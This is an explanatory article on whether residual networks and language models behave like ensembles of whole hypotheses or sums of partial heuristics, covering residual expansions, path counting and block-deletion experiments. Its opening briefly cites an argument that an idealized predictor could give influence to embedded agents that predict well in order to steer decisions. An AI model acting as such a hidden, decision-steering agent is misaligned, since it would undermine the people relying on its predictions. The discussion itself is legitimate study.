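# Residual Networks as Implicit Ensembles and Bag-of-Heuristics Solutions in Language Models

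## What is the difference between a mixture of hypotheses and a sum of fragments?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers train and run the network as a single model, but several findings suggest that it works like many smaller predictors added together. Some image classifiers keep working after a layer is removed. A training method called dropout trains a huge number of copies of one network at once, each with some parts removed. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, do arithmetic by adding up the effects of simple rules. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) call it a popular intuition that very deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones.

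The parts being added together might be rival hypotheses, each able to do the whole job, or pieces of a single solution, none of which could do the job alone. The question of which arrangement applies came up because of an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reviews. He argues that an idealized predictor that weighs every possible program would give influence to programs containing agents that predict well in order to steer decisions. He applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, where its strength depends partly on whether a network contains whole rival predictors.

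### Layers, residual blocks and logits

A network represents its input as a list of numbers. A layer computes many weighted sums of the list's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes on the results as a new list. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input.

A residual block adds its output to its input instead. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines the block as

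y = x + F(x)

where x is the list going in, y is the list coming out and F is a short stack of layers. If F produces only zeros, the input passes through unchanged. The addition itself needs no extra parameters. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is also a residual architecture. In such a network the final list is the original input plus one contribution from each block, though every block computes its contribution from the running total of everything before it.

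At the end the network turns its final list into one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

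### Why averaging predictors helps

An ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs someone combines, usually by averaging. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two predictors give 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, or 6.5 on average. Their mean prediction, 10.5, has a squared error of only 0.25. The missing 6.25 is exactly the spread of the two predictions around their own mean. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Why it helps to combine models*, derive the general rule for a target t, predictions y_i and their average ȳ:

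average of (t − y_i)² = (t − ȳ)² + average of (y_i − ȳ)²

The left side is the expected error of a randomly chosen predictor. The error of the average prediction is lower by the amount the predictors disagree. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this result to many other measures of error. For each one, the formula for the ensemble's expected error subtracts a term for diversity among the members.

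The rule compares the average with a random member, not the best one, and on any single case some member may well do better than the group. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all the members share. If two predictors both wrongly give 13, their mean is also 13.

### A mixture of whole hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture is an ensemble with a particular rule for setting the weights. Each hypothesis h gives a probability p_h(y|x) to every possible answer y on every input x, and the mixture's forecast is

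p(y|x) = Σ_h w_h p_h(y|x)

The weight w_h is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability multiplied by the probability that it gave to everything observed so far. (Engineers also call a network's parameters "weights". Here the word means the share that a part has in a combined forecast.)

Take a sequence that begins 2, 4. The hypothesis "add two" gives probability 0.9 to 6 as the next number and 0.01 to 8. The hypothesis "double" gives 0.9 to 8 and 0.01 to 6. Both spread their remaining 0.09 over other numbers, both fit the first two terms equally well, and both have a prior of one half. The mixture then gives 6 a probability of

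0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455

and gives 8 the same.

Now the next number turns out to be 8. The weight of "double" becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that of "add two" to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Dividing each by their total gives "double" a weight of 98.9% and "add two" a weight of 1.1%. If each hypothesis again gives a probability of 0.9 to its own prediction and 0.01 to the other's, the mixture now gives 16 a probability of about 0.89 and 10 a probability of about 0.02.

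The evidence moved weight from one hypothesis to the other without changing either one, and each gained or lost weight as a whole. "Add two" also stayed in the mixture. If a 10 followed the 8, the likelihoods would be 90 to 1 in its favor, and the weights would return to exactly one half each. A whole hypothesis can lose almost all its influence in a mixture and regain it after one observation.

"Add two" and "double" are whole hypotheses in the sense that each alone gives a full prediction for every input in the domain. The standard theory of universal prediction also mixes whole hypotheses. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter defines the mixture as a weighted sum of complete probability distributions and argues for priors that halve with every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description.

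Bayesian methods for neural networks also work this way. Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, makes predictions by averaging over possible settings of the parameters, each weighted by its posterior probability. Hinton and colleagues give a small example in which a network has six parameters that can each take nine values, making 9^6, or 531,441, possible networks. The method scores each network on the training data and averages their predictions, weighted by those scores. Each component of this mixture is an entire network rather than part of one.

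### Fragments

By contrast, the rule "the next number is even" is a fragment. After 2, 4, it favours 6, 8, 10 and 400 equally. It narrows the answer but gives no definite probability to any number. A fragment is a part that applies only on some inputs, or only narrows the answer, and must be combined with other parts to make a prediction.

Bayes' rule can't update a fragment that doesn't give the data a definite probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) contrasts the complete hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time with the partial hypothesis that its rate lies between 50% and 75%. The complete hypothesis gives three heads in a row a probability of 0.343. The partial one allows anything from 0.125 to 0.42, so the usual update has no single value to multiply the prior by.

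Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, treats such rules as sets of probability distributions. Some of these fragments restrict the forecast only at certain times, such as a rule that every second observation repeats the one before. Others apply at every step but fix only a property of the answer, such as a rule that the answer is odd.

Fragments can still add up to a sharp forecast. Suppose the candidates are 5, 6, 7 and 8. One rule adds 2 to the logit of every even number, and another adds 2 to the logit of every power of two. The logits are then 0, 2, 0 and 4, and softmax gives 8 a probability of 85%. This looks much like the forecast of "double", but no part of the system doubles anything. Without the power-of-two rule, 6 and 8 would tie at 44% each.

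Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them, whereas a mixture averages the probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, two models assign three answers the probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their average is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), while their rescaled product is about (0.13, 0.67, 0.21).

Filling in what a fragment leaves out can sometimes turn it into a whole hypothesis. Suppose every second bit in a string repeats the one before it, and the other bits are free. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, the standard idealized mixture over programs, can fail to learn even this pattern. The proof chooses the free bits using the predictor's own forecasts, and the predictor then falls short of certainty by a fixed margin at infinitely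 many of the repeated bits.

Kusum's remedy is to build a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to the repeated bit wherever the rule applies and copies the mixture's own forecast everywhere else. This requires a mixture whose forecasts are available to the hypotheses inside it, which Kusum gets from a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The completed rule has a definite probability for every sequence, so it can be weighted against the other hypotheses, and the length of its description limits the mixture's total disadvantage against it. If that description is 20 bits long, overhead included, the mixture can give the correct repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. The completed rule still depends on the mixture, because without the mixture's forecasts it would have no probabilities where the original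 rule doesn't apply.

### Weights set by evidence and weights set by the input

In the number example, the weights depend on how well each hypothesis has predicted so far. There is another way to set them. In a mixture of experts, a separate component called a gate looks at the present input and decides how much each expert contributes. Rushing (2025), in *Peirce in the Machine*, writes the two schemes side by side:

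ensemble or Bayesian mixture: Σ_i w_i f_i(y|x)

mixture of experts: Σ_i G_i(x) f_i(y|x)

Once the data have fixed the w_i, they are the same for every input x, while the G_i(x) change from one input to the next. For instance, a gate might give "double" full weight whenever a sequence starts with an even number, even if "double" has repeatedly failed on the current sequence.

The distinction affects what the combination can compute. A fixed-weight average of straight lines is another straight line, but a gate can use one line on the left of a graph and a different one on the right. It can therefore approximate a curve, which is in effect a new hypothesis that none of the individual lines contains. Rushing tested this on noisy data from polynomials of degree one to five. Mixtures of two, three or four linear experts matched or beat a Bayesian average of linear models on held-out data, with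 the widest gaps on the higher-degree curves.

In language models the two kinds of weight can overlap, because the input may include the past evidence. For example, the prompt 2, 4, 8 shows that "add two" predicted the 4 correctly but not the 8. A gate could in principle use that evidence to reproduce the Bayesian weights. Telling the two apart therefore requires testing whether a part's influence depends on its past success, not just whether it varies with the input.

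How a network is trained also affects which kind of part to expect. Hinton and colleagues point out that scoring only the average of several predictors trains them to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the target is 10 and one of two predictors gives 13. The average is correct only if the other gives 7, so training pushes it towards 7 even if it started at 10. Scoring each predictor separately, weighted by how often a gate picks it, instead pushes each to specialize in the cases it already handles best. Ordinary training scores a network's final output, to which all the blocks contribute, so there is some reason to expect parts that are wrong on their own but make up for one another's errors. However, several complete solutions could also develop side by side in one network.

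### Three tests

Three questions help to tell whole hypotheses from fragments inside a trained network.

1. Does the part alone answer every input?
2. Do the parts disagree on new inputs?
3. Does evidence shift weight between the parts as wholes?

A part can answer alone if it does the task tolerably well across the whole domain with the other parts removed. Producing a probability distribution isn't enough, because softmax turns any list of logits into one. The evenness rule by itself would yield a distribution with 6 and 8 tied, and a rule that doesn't apply to an input would give every answer equal probability.

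Disagreement has to mean incompatible answers, not just different contributions. "Even" and "power of two" are different descriptions, but both are true of 8. "Add two" and "double" both fit the sequence 2, 4, but the first gives 6 as the next number and the second gives 8. New inputs matter because rival hypotheses may give the same answers on the training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, and then generalize differently.

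The evidence test is the hardest to pass. When a part predicts well, its influence must rise across all its predictions together, as seeing 8 raised the weight of "double" for every later number. This might happen during training or within a single prompt. A Bayesian mixture passes all three tests. An ordinary averaged ensemble has complete members that can disagree, but its weights stay fixed regardless of how well each member predicts. A mixture of experts may contain complete predictors, though an expert that never trained on some region of the inputs may be useless there, and the gate sets the weights according to the input. The two rules that together favoured 8 fail because neither can answer every input alone. The evenness rule cannot choose between 6 and 8, and the power-of-two rule cannot choose between 8 and 16.

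## In what sense is a residual network a collection of paths?

The ensemble reading of residual networks comes from expanding the block formula y = x + F(x), which lets a signal go through F or around it. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) treated every combination of these choices across the blocks as a separate path through the network. They called this the unraveled view.

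### Unraveling three blocks

Let y0 be the list of numbers that enters the first block, and let y1, y2 and y3 be the lists that leave the three blocks. The last block computes

y3 = y2 + F3(y2)

Since y2 = y1 + F2(y1), this is the same as

y3 = [y1 + F2(y1)] + F3(y1 + F2(y1))

and since y1 = y0 + F1(y0), it is also

y3 = [y0 + F1(y0) + F2(y0 + F1(y0))] + F3(y0 + F1(y0) + F2(y0 + F1(y0)))

The first line contains y2 twice, the second contains y1 four times, and the third contains y0 eight times. Each y0 starts one path, and the functions around it are the blocks that the path enters. The first y0 has no function around it, so its path skips every block. The last y0 is inside F1, which is inside F2, which is inside F3, so its path enters all three blocks.

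Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Each path can be labeled with a string of n binary digits, with 1 for a block it enters and 0 for a block it skips. In a three-block network, 101 is the path through the first and third blocks. Veit and colleagues studied a 54-block network, which has about 18 quadrillion paths.

The number of paths that pass through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!). For three blocks, this gives one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. The lengths follow the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, so in a deep network they cluster around n/2. In the 54-block network, over 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, and only one passes through all 54.

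A large number of paths isn't by itself evidence of an ensemble. Veit and colleagues point out that one can also unravel an ordinary network into paths that each pass through one neuron per layer. Three layers of 100 neurons give a million paths, all the same length. They base their case for ensemble-like behavior on experiments in which they deleted blocks from trained networks, but they still wrote that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

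### Why the paths don't add up

The last line of the derivation has eight paths but is a sum of only four terms: y0, F1(y0), the output of F2 and the output of F3. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, note that the number of terms grows only linearly with depth. The other paths merge inside the later blocks. F3 acts once, on an input that already combines four paths, and its output doesn't generally split into four parts.

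A two-block example shows the problem. Let each list be a single number, with y0 = 1, F1(z) = 0.5z and F2(z) = z². The first block gives y1 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The second gives y2 = 1.5 + 1.5² = 3.75.

Now treat each path as a function of its own, applied to the original input:

- Skipping both blocks gives 1.
- Entering only F1 gives 0.5.
- Entering only F2 gives 1² = 1.
- Entering both gives 0.5² = 0.25.

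These add up to 2.75, which is 1 too low, because F2 squares the sum 1 + 0.5, and (1 + 0.5)² = 1² + 2 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5². The missing 1 is the cross term, 2 × 1 × 0.5. It arises only because two signals enter F2 together, and it belongs to neither path.

If F2 were linear, say F2(z) = 2z, the four paths would sum to the true output. The output would be 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, and the paths would give 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5. For the two to match on every input, each block after the first must satisfy F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b), so a continuous block must be linear. Chen and colleagues show that a linear network is in general an exact sum of 2^n path functions. However, a stack of linear blocks is equivalent to a single linear function, which can do so little that practical networks use nonlinear blocks.

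The path sum is exact for the gradient even in a nonlinear network. The gradient measures how fast the output or the error changes when something earlier in the network changes. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, derives the gradient at a given layer as a sum over all the paths back to it, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. In the example, the derivative of y2 with respect to y0 is 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6. The 3 comes from the path that skips F1, but it still depends on F1, because it is the slope of F2 at 1.5, the point that F1 moved the signal to. Without F1, the slope would have been 2.

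### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn give a formula that includes the missing terms. They multiply each block's contribution by a constant λ, so that a block computes x + λF(x), and then sort everything in the output by powers of λ. For n blocks acting on an input z the result is

R(z) = z + λ Σ_i F_i(z) + λ² Σ_{i<j} F_j′(z) F_i(z) + O(λ³)

The last symbol stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as λ³ when λ approaches zero.

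The zeroth-order term passes the input through unchanged, so if the layers before and after the blocks are linear, this term alone gives a linear model. There are n first-order terms, one for each block, and in each term the block acts on the original input as though no other block existed.

The second order has a term F_j′(z)F_i(z) for every pair of blocks, n(n − 1)/2 in all. F_j′(z) is the derivative of the later block, the rate at which its output changes as its input moves away from z. When z is a list of numbers, the derivative is a matrix of such rates. The earlier block moves that input by F_i(z), so the product estimates how much the later block's output changes as a result.

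The proof is by induction on the number of blocks. If the formula holds for the first n − 1 blocks, their output is z plus small corrections. Block n takes that output as its input. Expanding its contribution in a Taylor series around z gives λF_n(z), the new first-order term, plus λ² times the sum of F_n′(z)F_i(z) over all earlier blocks i, the new pairs.

In the numerical example, λ is 1. The zeroth-order term is 1, and the first-order terms add 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The derivative of z² is 2z, so F2′(1) is 2 and the second-order term is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the cross term that the separate paths missed. The total so far is 3.5. The third-order term, which comes from the second derivative of F2, is ½ × F2″(1) × F1(1)² = ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, bringing the total to 3.75.

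By the theorem, when λ is small enough, a residual network is close to a base model plus a sum of one-block models, with corrections for pairs of blocks and then for more complicated combinations. The first-order part is a sum of separate functions of the input. This does not imply that any of these functions predicts well alone, because training fits each block to the running total it receives, not to z.

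Beyond first order, the word "ensemble" fits much less well. Dherin and Munn call the second-order sum an ensemble of models made of two blocks, but they note that the two blocks are not simply composed. In the example, a model that ran F1 and then F2 would output 0.25, while the second-order term is 1. That term corrects what F2 contributes, and no smaller network computes it as its own prediction. The terms also don't match the paths one to one. Two blocks have four paths, but this expansion has five terms because F1 enters the last one twice.

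The approximation can also fail when λ isn't small. The proof relies on derivatives at z, which don't reflect a nonlinearity that switches on elsewhere. Suppose F2(z) is instead zero up to 1.2 and z − 1.2 above it, a shape typical of the functions inside real blocks. At the input 1, F2 and all its derivatives are zero, so the expansion gives 1.5 even with every order included. The network's true output is 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. The theorem still holds, since the signal never reaches 1.2 for any λ below 0.4 and the expansion is exact there, but it doesn't cover λ = 1, the value in a standard residual network.

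### Why deeper networks need smaller contributions

At order k the expansion has at least n!/(k!(n − k)!) terms, or roughly n^k/k! for large n. If the terms are of similar size and point in the same direction, the output grows very rapidly with depth. In the simplest case, every block adds F(z) = z to its input, which doubles it, so 100 blocks multiply the input by about 10^30.

Setting λ = 1/n cancels the growth. Order k has about n^k/k! terms, each now multiplied by 1/n^k, and the first-order sum becomes an average over the blocks. If each of 100 blocks adds 1/100 of its input, the whole stack multiplies the original input by only 2.70.

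This assumes that the contributions point in the same direction. If each block instead adds or subtracts a fraction of its input at random, most of the changes cancel, and their total grows like the square root of n. Over 100 blocks, a factor of 1/n then typically changes the input by only about 10%, whereas with 1/√n the output is typically 1.6 times the size of the input.

Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved a general version of this for networks at the start of training, when engineers usually set each layer's parameters independently at random. Factors much larger than 1/√n make the signal explode, and much smaller ones make the network close to the identity function. If the parameters instead vary smoothly from layer to layer, the critical factor is 1/n. Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026), in *Correlated initialization of deep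 residual networks*, studied the cases in between. For Gaussian parameters whose correlation falls off with the distance d between layers roughly as d^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the right factor is roughly n^(−(1 − α/2)), or n^(−0.75) when α is 0.5.

Dherin and Munn tested the two main choices on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deep residual networks normally include batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and so limits their growth. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and a dash means training failed.

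| Factor on each block | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 1, without | 85.2 | – | – |
| 1/n, without | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| 1/√n, without | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Both factors, 1/n and 1/√n, made very deep networks trainable without normalization, as the term count predicts. But networks scaled by 1/√n were more accurate, clearly so at 1,000 blocks. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher orders too much, since it shrinks order k to about 1/k!. If they are right, the simple sum of one-block models describes the more accurate networks less well.

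### Other ways to divide the output

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, build on boosting, a method that trains a series of weak classifiers, each concentrating on the examples earlier ones got wrong. They attach a temporary linear classifier to the running total after each block. Each block's part is the difference between the scaled scores of two successive classifiers. If the scaled scores are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the parts are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the final 0.9.

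The intermediate scores cancel whatever their values, so the sum alone doesn't show that any block is a useful predictor. If each classifier also improves on the previous one by a margin γ, with a restriction on how their errors correlate, the training error of T blocks trained in sequence is at most e^(−Tγ²/2), or about 1% for 100 blocks and a γ of 0.3. The complete predictors here are the shallower networks with their temporary classifiers. The final output is the score of the deepest one, reached through successive revisions by the blocks, rather than an average of them all. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from "a naive (weighted) ensemble".

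Chen and colleagues' jet expansions apply to transformers. Where several signals enter a block together, the method takes a Taylor approximation of the block around each signal separately and combines the approximations with weights that add up to 1. This gives one term per path, plus a remainder for what the terms miss. In the two-block example, F2 contributes 2.25. With equal weights and first derivatives only, the method assigns 1 to the path that skips F1 and 0.625 to the path through both blocks, leaving a remainder of 0.625. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 change these terms to 1.8 and 0.125, and the remainder to 0.325. A path's contribution therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices, and in general, adding more derivatives need not bring the remainder to zero.

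The terms can still be informative. Chen and colleagues found that, for several GPT models, the sum of the terms pointed in nearly the same direction as each model's actual logits. In the language model OLMo-7B, a path through one feed-forward layer raised the scores of continuations that add "-ing" to the current word.

A third method leaves no remainder. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) switch blocks on and off in every combination and assign to each set of blocks the part of the output that its smaller subsets don't explain. In the example, the output is 1 with both blocks off, 1.5 with only F1 on, 2 with only F2 on and 3.75 with both on. The baseline is therefore 1, F1 adds 0.5, F2 adds 1, and the pair adds another 1.25.

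They did this for two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 with 8 blocks and ResNet-34 with 16. In ResNet-18, interactions among four to six blocks made up about 72% of the total squared size, and those among three or fewer about 14%. These percentages are not shares of the prediction, because large interactions can cancel one another. Even so, the results show that one can't rebuild the output from single blocks and a few pairs.

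Yan and colleagues also shrank every block's contribution without retraining. At a tenth of the normal size, single-block effects dominated in ResNet-18, as the expansion in λ predicts. But even at half size, the network agreed with its original predictions on only 5% of the images.

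## Do the paths behave like members of an ensemble?

The members of an ordinary ensemble work independently, so removing one leaves the predictions of the others unchanged. Veit and colleagues looked for the same independence among the paths of a trained residual network. They mainly studied a 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, and compared it with a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual blocks. They trained both networks in the standard way and then damaged them without retraining.

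### Deleting and reordering blocks

Deleting a block means replacing y = x + F(x) with y = x. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level with ten classes. Deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, but the error rose modestly when the block was one of the few that downsample, or shrink the grid on which the network represents the image. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave similar results.

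Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. A VGG network has only one path through its layers, so deleting a layer breaks that path, whereas deleting one of n residual blocks leaves half of the 2^n paths intact.

The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted at random, as it does when an ensemble loses members. It was about 6% for the intact network and about 20% with ten blocks deleted. With twenty deleted, performance dropped severely.

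Another experiment swapped random pairs of blocks, excluding those that downsample. Swapping two neighboring blocks reverses their order on the quarter of the paths that enter both, so the network has to use paths it never trained. The error again rose gradually with the amount of reordering.

### Why the number of paths doesn't explain the results

Deleting ten blocks more than tripled the error, even though it left 2^44 of the original 2^54 paths, or about 18 trillion. (This is about a thousandth of the paths; the paper's figure of roughly a millionth is wrong.) Each extra member of an ensemble helps less than the one before, so an average of 18 trillion independent predictors would be practically as good as an average of 18 quadrillion.

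Veit and colleagues reply that deletions mostly remove long paths, while the short ones matter most. If d of n blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After ten deletions, 34% of the 5-block paths survive, but only 8% of the 11-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. After twenty, the figures for 5 and 11 blocks are 9% and 0.3%. But that 0.3% still amounts to 286 million paths, far more than an ensemble of independent members would need. The network therefore didn't fail because it ran out of paths to average.

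A likelier explanation is that the paths depend on one another. All 18 quadrillion are built from the same 54 blocks, and two paths chosen at random share 13 or 14 blocks on average. Dherin and Munn, who defend the ensemble view, call this parameter sharing a key difference from traditional ensembles. Deleting a block also changes the input to every later block, so even the surviving paths contribute differently than before.

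Path counting also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. Deleting any block halves the number of paths, but deleting a downsampling block hurts performance more than deleting other blocks.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient passes through paths of each length. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through F in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others, which isolates the gradient of one path of length k. They took 1,000 measurements for each length.

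Gradient size fell roughly exponentially with path length. Very short paths carry large gradients but are rare, and the most common paths, about 27 blocks long, carry almost no gradient. Veit and colleagues multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

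Multiplying in this way assumes that the gradients of different paths don't cancel. If they pointed in random directions, their total would grow only with the square root of their number. This would reduce the share of the most numerous paths and shift the range towards even shorter ones, so the conclusion that long paths contribute little doesn't depend on the assumption.

As a check, they trained a new network from scratch using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. The paths through 23 blocks have an average length of 11.5, in the middle of the effective range. This network's error was 5.96%, which is not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% error of the network trained in full.

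Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training this classifier, but neither experiment shows that a short path can predict anything on its own. The gradient measurement isolates a path only in the backward pass, after the forward pass has used all 54 blocks. In the retraining experiment, every update used 23 blocks together, which form about 8 million paths.

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, accepted the gradient result but rejected the exponential ensemble. They counted only one sub-network per block, plus the unchanged input, because paths merge inside nonlinear blocks. They also argued that when a network is much deeper than the gradient can reach, a late block sends almost no signal back through itself to the early ones, so it trains on features it can't help shape. They concluded that the deepest networks of the time had too many blocks. Their wider classifiers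 with fewer blocks, the best of which had 17, clearly outperformed a 200-layer residual network on ImageNet.

### More paths with fewer layers

If a deep residual network is really a collection of shallow ones, then a shallow network with enough paths should match it. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting several functions side by side in each block:

y = x + F_1(x) + F_2(x) + … + F_k(x)

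Each function can be entered or skipped, so a network of n blocks with k functions per block has 2^(kn) paths. The table compares networks with about 1.7 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. Their path counts follow from their block counts of 54, 6 and 3.

| Layers | Functions per block | Paths | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 2^54 | 6.37 to 6.61 |
| 14 | 10 | 2^60 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 23 | 2^69 | 7.37 |

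The two 110-layer figures come from earlier publications on two versions of the design. Abdi and Nahavandi took the 14-layer result as support for the ensemble view. But in a separate set of five runs, their own 110-layer network had a median error of 6.02%, which makes the match look less close.

The 8-layer network has the most paths and the highest error. In other comparisons with equal parameters, an 8-layer network with four functions per block did worse than an ordinary 24-layer one (9.28% error against 7.75%), while a 30-layer version did slightly better than the 110-layer network (5.89% against 6.02%). Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that, for this task and design, extra paths don't make up for missing depth below about 20 layers.

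Functions placed side by side also receive the same input and add their outputs, so together they are equivalent to one wider function. The experiment shows that width can replace much of the depth beyond about 20 layers, but not that the separate functions, or the paths through them, are predictors on their own.

### Training with missing blocks

In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) trained residual networks to work with blocks missing. Their method skips a random set of blocks for each batch of images. The chance of keeping a block falls steadily from nearly 1 at the start of the network to 0.5 at the end, so on average about 40 of 54 blocks are active. At test time, the method uses every block and multiplies each block's contribution by the probability of keeping it during training.

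Training with stochastic depth reduced the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, and that of a 1,202-layer network from 6.67% to 4.91%. It did not help on ImageNet, where the error was 21.98%, compared with 21.78% for ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the improvement. Shorter networks pass stronger gradients to their early layers, and the method can also be seen as training an ensemble of 2^54 networks that share parameters. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations. The final network runs once with scaled blocks instead of averaging all 2^54 predictions. When the blocks are nonlinear, the result only approximates that average.

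The members of this ensemble are sub-networks rather than paths. Keeping the first and third of three blocks gives a sub-network with four paths: one that skips both blocks, two that enter one of them, and one that enters both. Only the last is the path labeled 101. Deleting blocks therefore tests whether sub-networks can predict, and many clearly can. A network with 53 of its 54 blocks gives a full prediction for every image, but it is almost the same as the original network. Averaging sub-networks helps only if they make different errors, and the deletion experiments measured only their accuracy.

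Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more robust than an ordinarily trained network, and the improvement was mainly at the downsampling blocks. Ordinary training had already made most single blocks dispensable, even though it never removes any blocks.

### Iterative refinement

The main rival to the ensemble view is that the blocks repeatedly improve one shared estimate. Suppose the correct value of some feature is 10. The first block gives 8, and the next three add 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other blocks' outputs don't change, removing the third block leaves 9.6, which is close enough for most purposes, while removing the first leaves 2. The network tolerates the loss of a late block because that block makes a small correction, even though its output of 0.4 is not itself an estimate of 10.

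Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed this account in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They divide a residual network into stages, with a new stage starting wherever the size of the representation changes. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks refine it. Deleting a refining block makes the next block's input slightly less accurate but doesn't change which features it represents. Reordering these blocks does limited damage for the same reason. The account also explains why downsampling blocks matter more, since they move the network to a new kind of representation.

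In the formal version by Greff and colleagues, each block's value for a feature equals the final value on average, and the errors shrink from block to block. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed within each stage. The last stage, which has three blocks, underestimated its final values. The narrowing is fairly weak evidence if a stage's output is used as the true value, because the error must then be zero at the last block.

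Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a more specific prediction. Let h_j be the list of numbers entering block j and L the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If each block makes a small change, then the loss after the last block is approximately

L(h_i) + Σ_{j≥i} F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Each term is negative when a block moves the representation in a direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore encourages every block to act like a small step of gradient descent on the representation of one image rather than on the network's parameters.

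Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the blocks in four kinds of residual network did point against the gradient on average, and that later blocks did so more strongly. When they attached the final classifier after each block in the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next.

They then repeated the deletion experiment. The 110-layer network again tolerated the loss of any one block, and so did a wide network with 12 blocks. But in two other designs, with 10 and 30 blocks, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. In these two designs, the first block made a change up to twice the size of its input. All four networks have skip connections and lose half their paths when any one block is deleted, so neither fact explains why the results differ. The amount a block changes the representation predicts how much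 damage deleting it does.

Refinement also suggests that using a late block more than once might help. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the signal from growing too large. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on the test images where a small change in probability would change whether the answer was right, about 51 in each run. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the test loss got worse. The later blocks are not identical, though, and sharing one set of parameters among those in each stage worked less well. Even with separate normalization for each block, the error was 6.62%, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network.

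### Small contributions

Part of the robustness may come simply from the size of the blocks' contributions. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated these sizes at the start of training. Without normalization, each block adds a signal with the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at every block. Batch normalization rescales the input to F, so each block adds a variance of about 1 to the running total. Block ℓ then supplies only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance in its output, which is 10% for the ninth block and less than 2% for the fifty-third.

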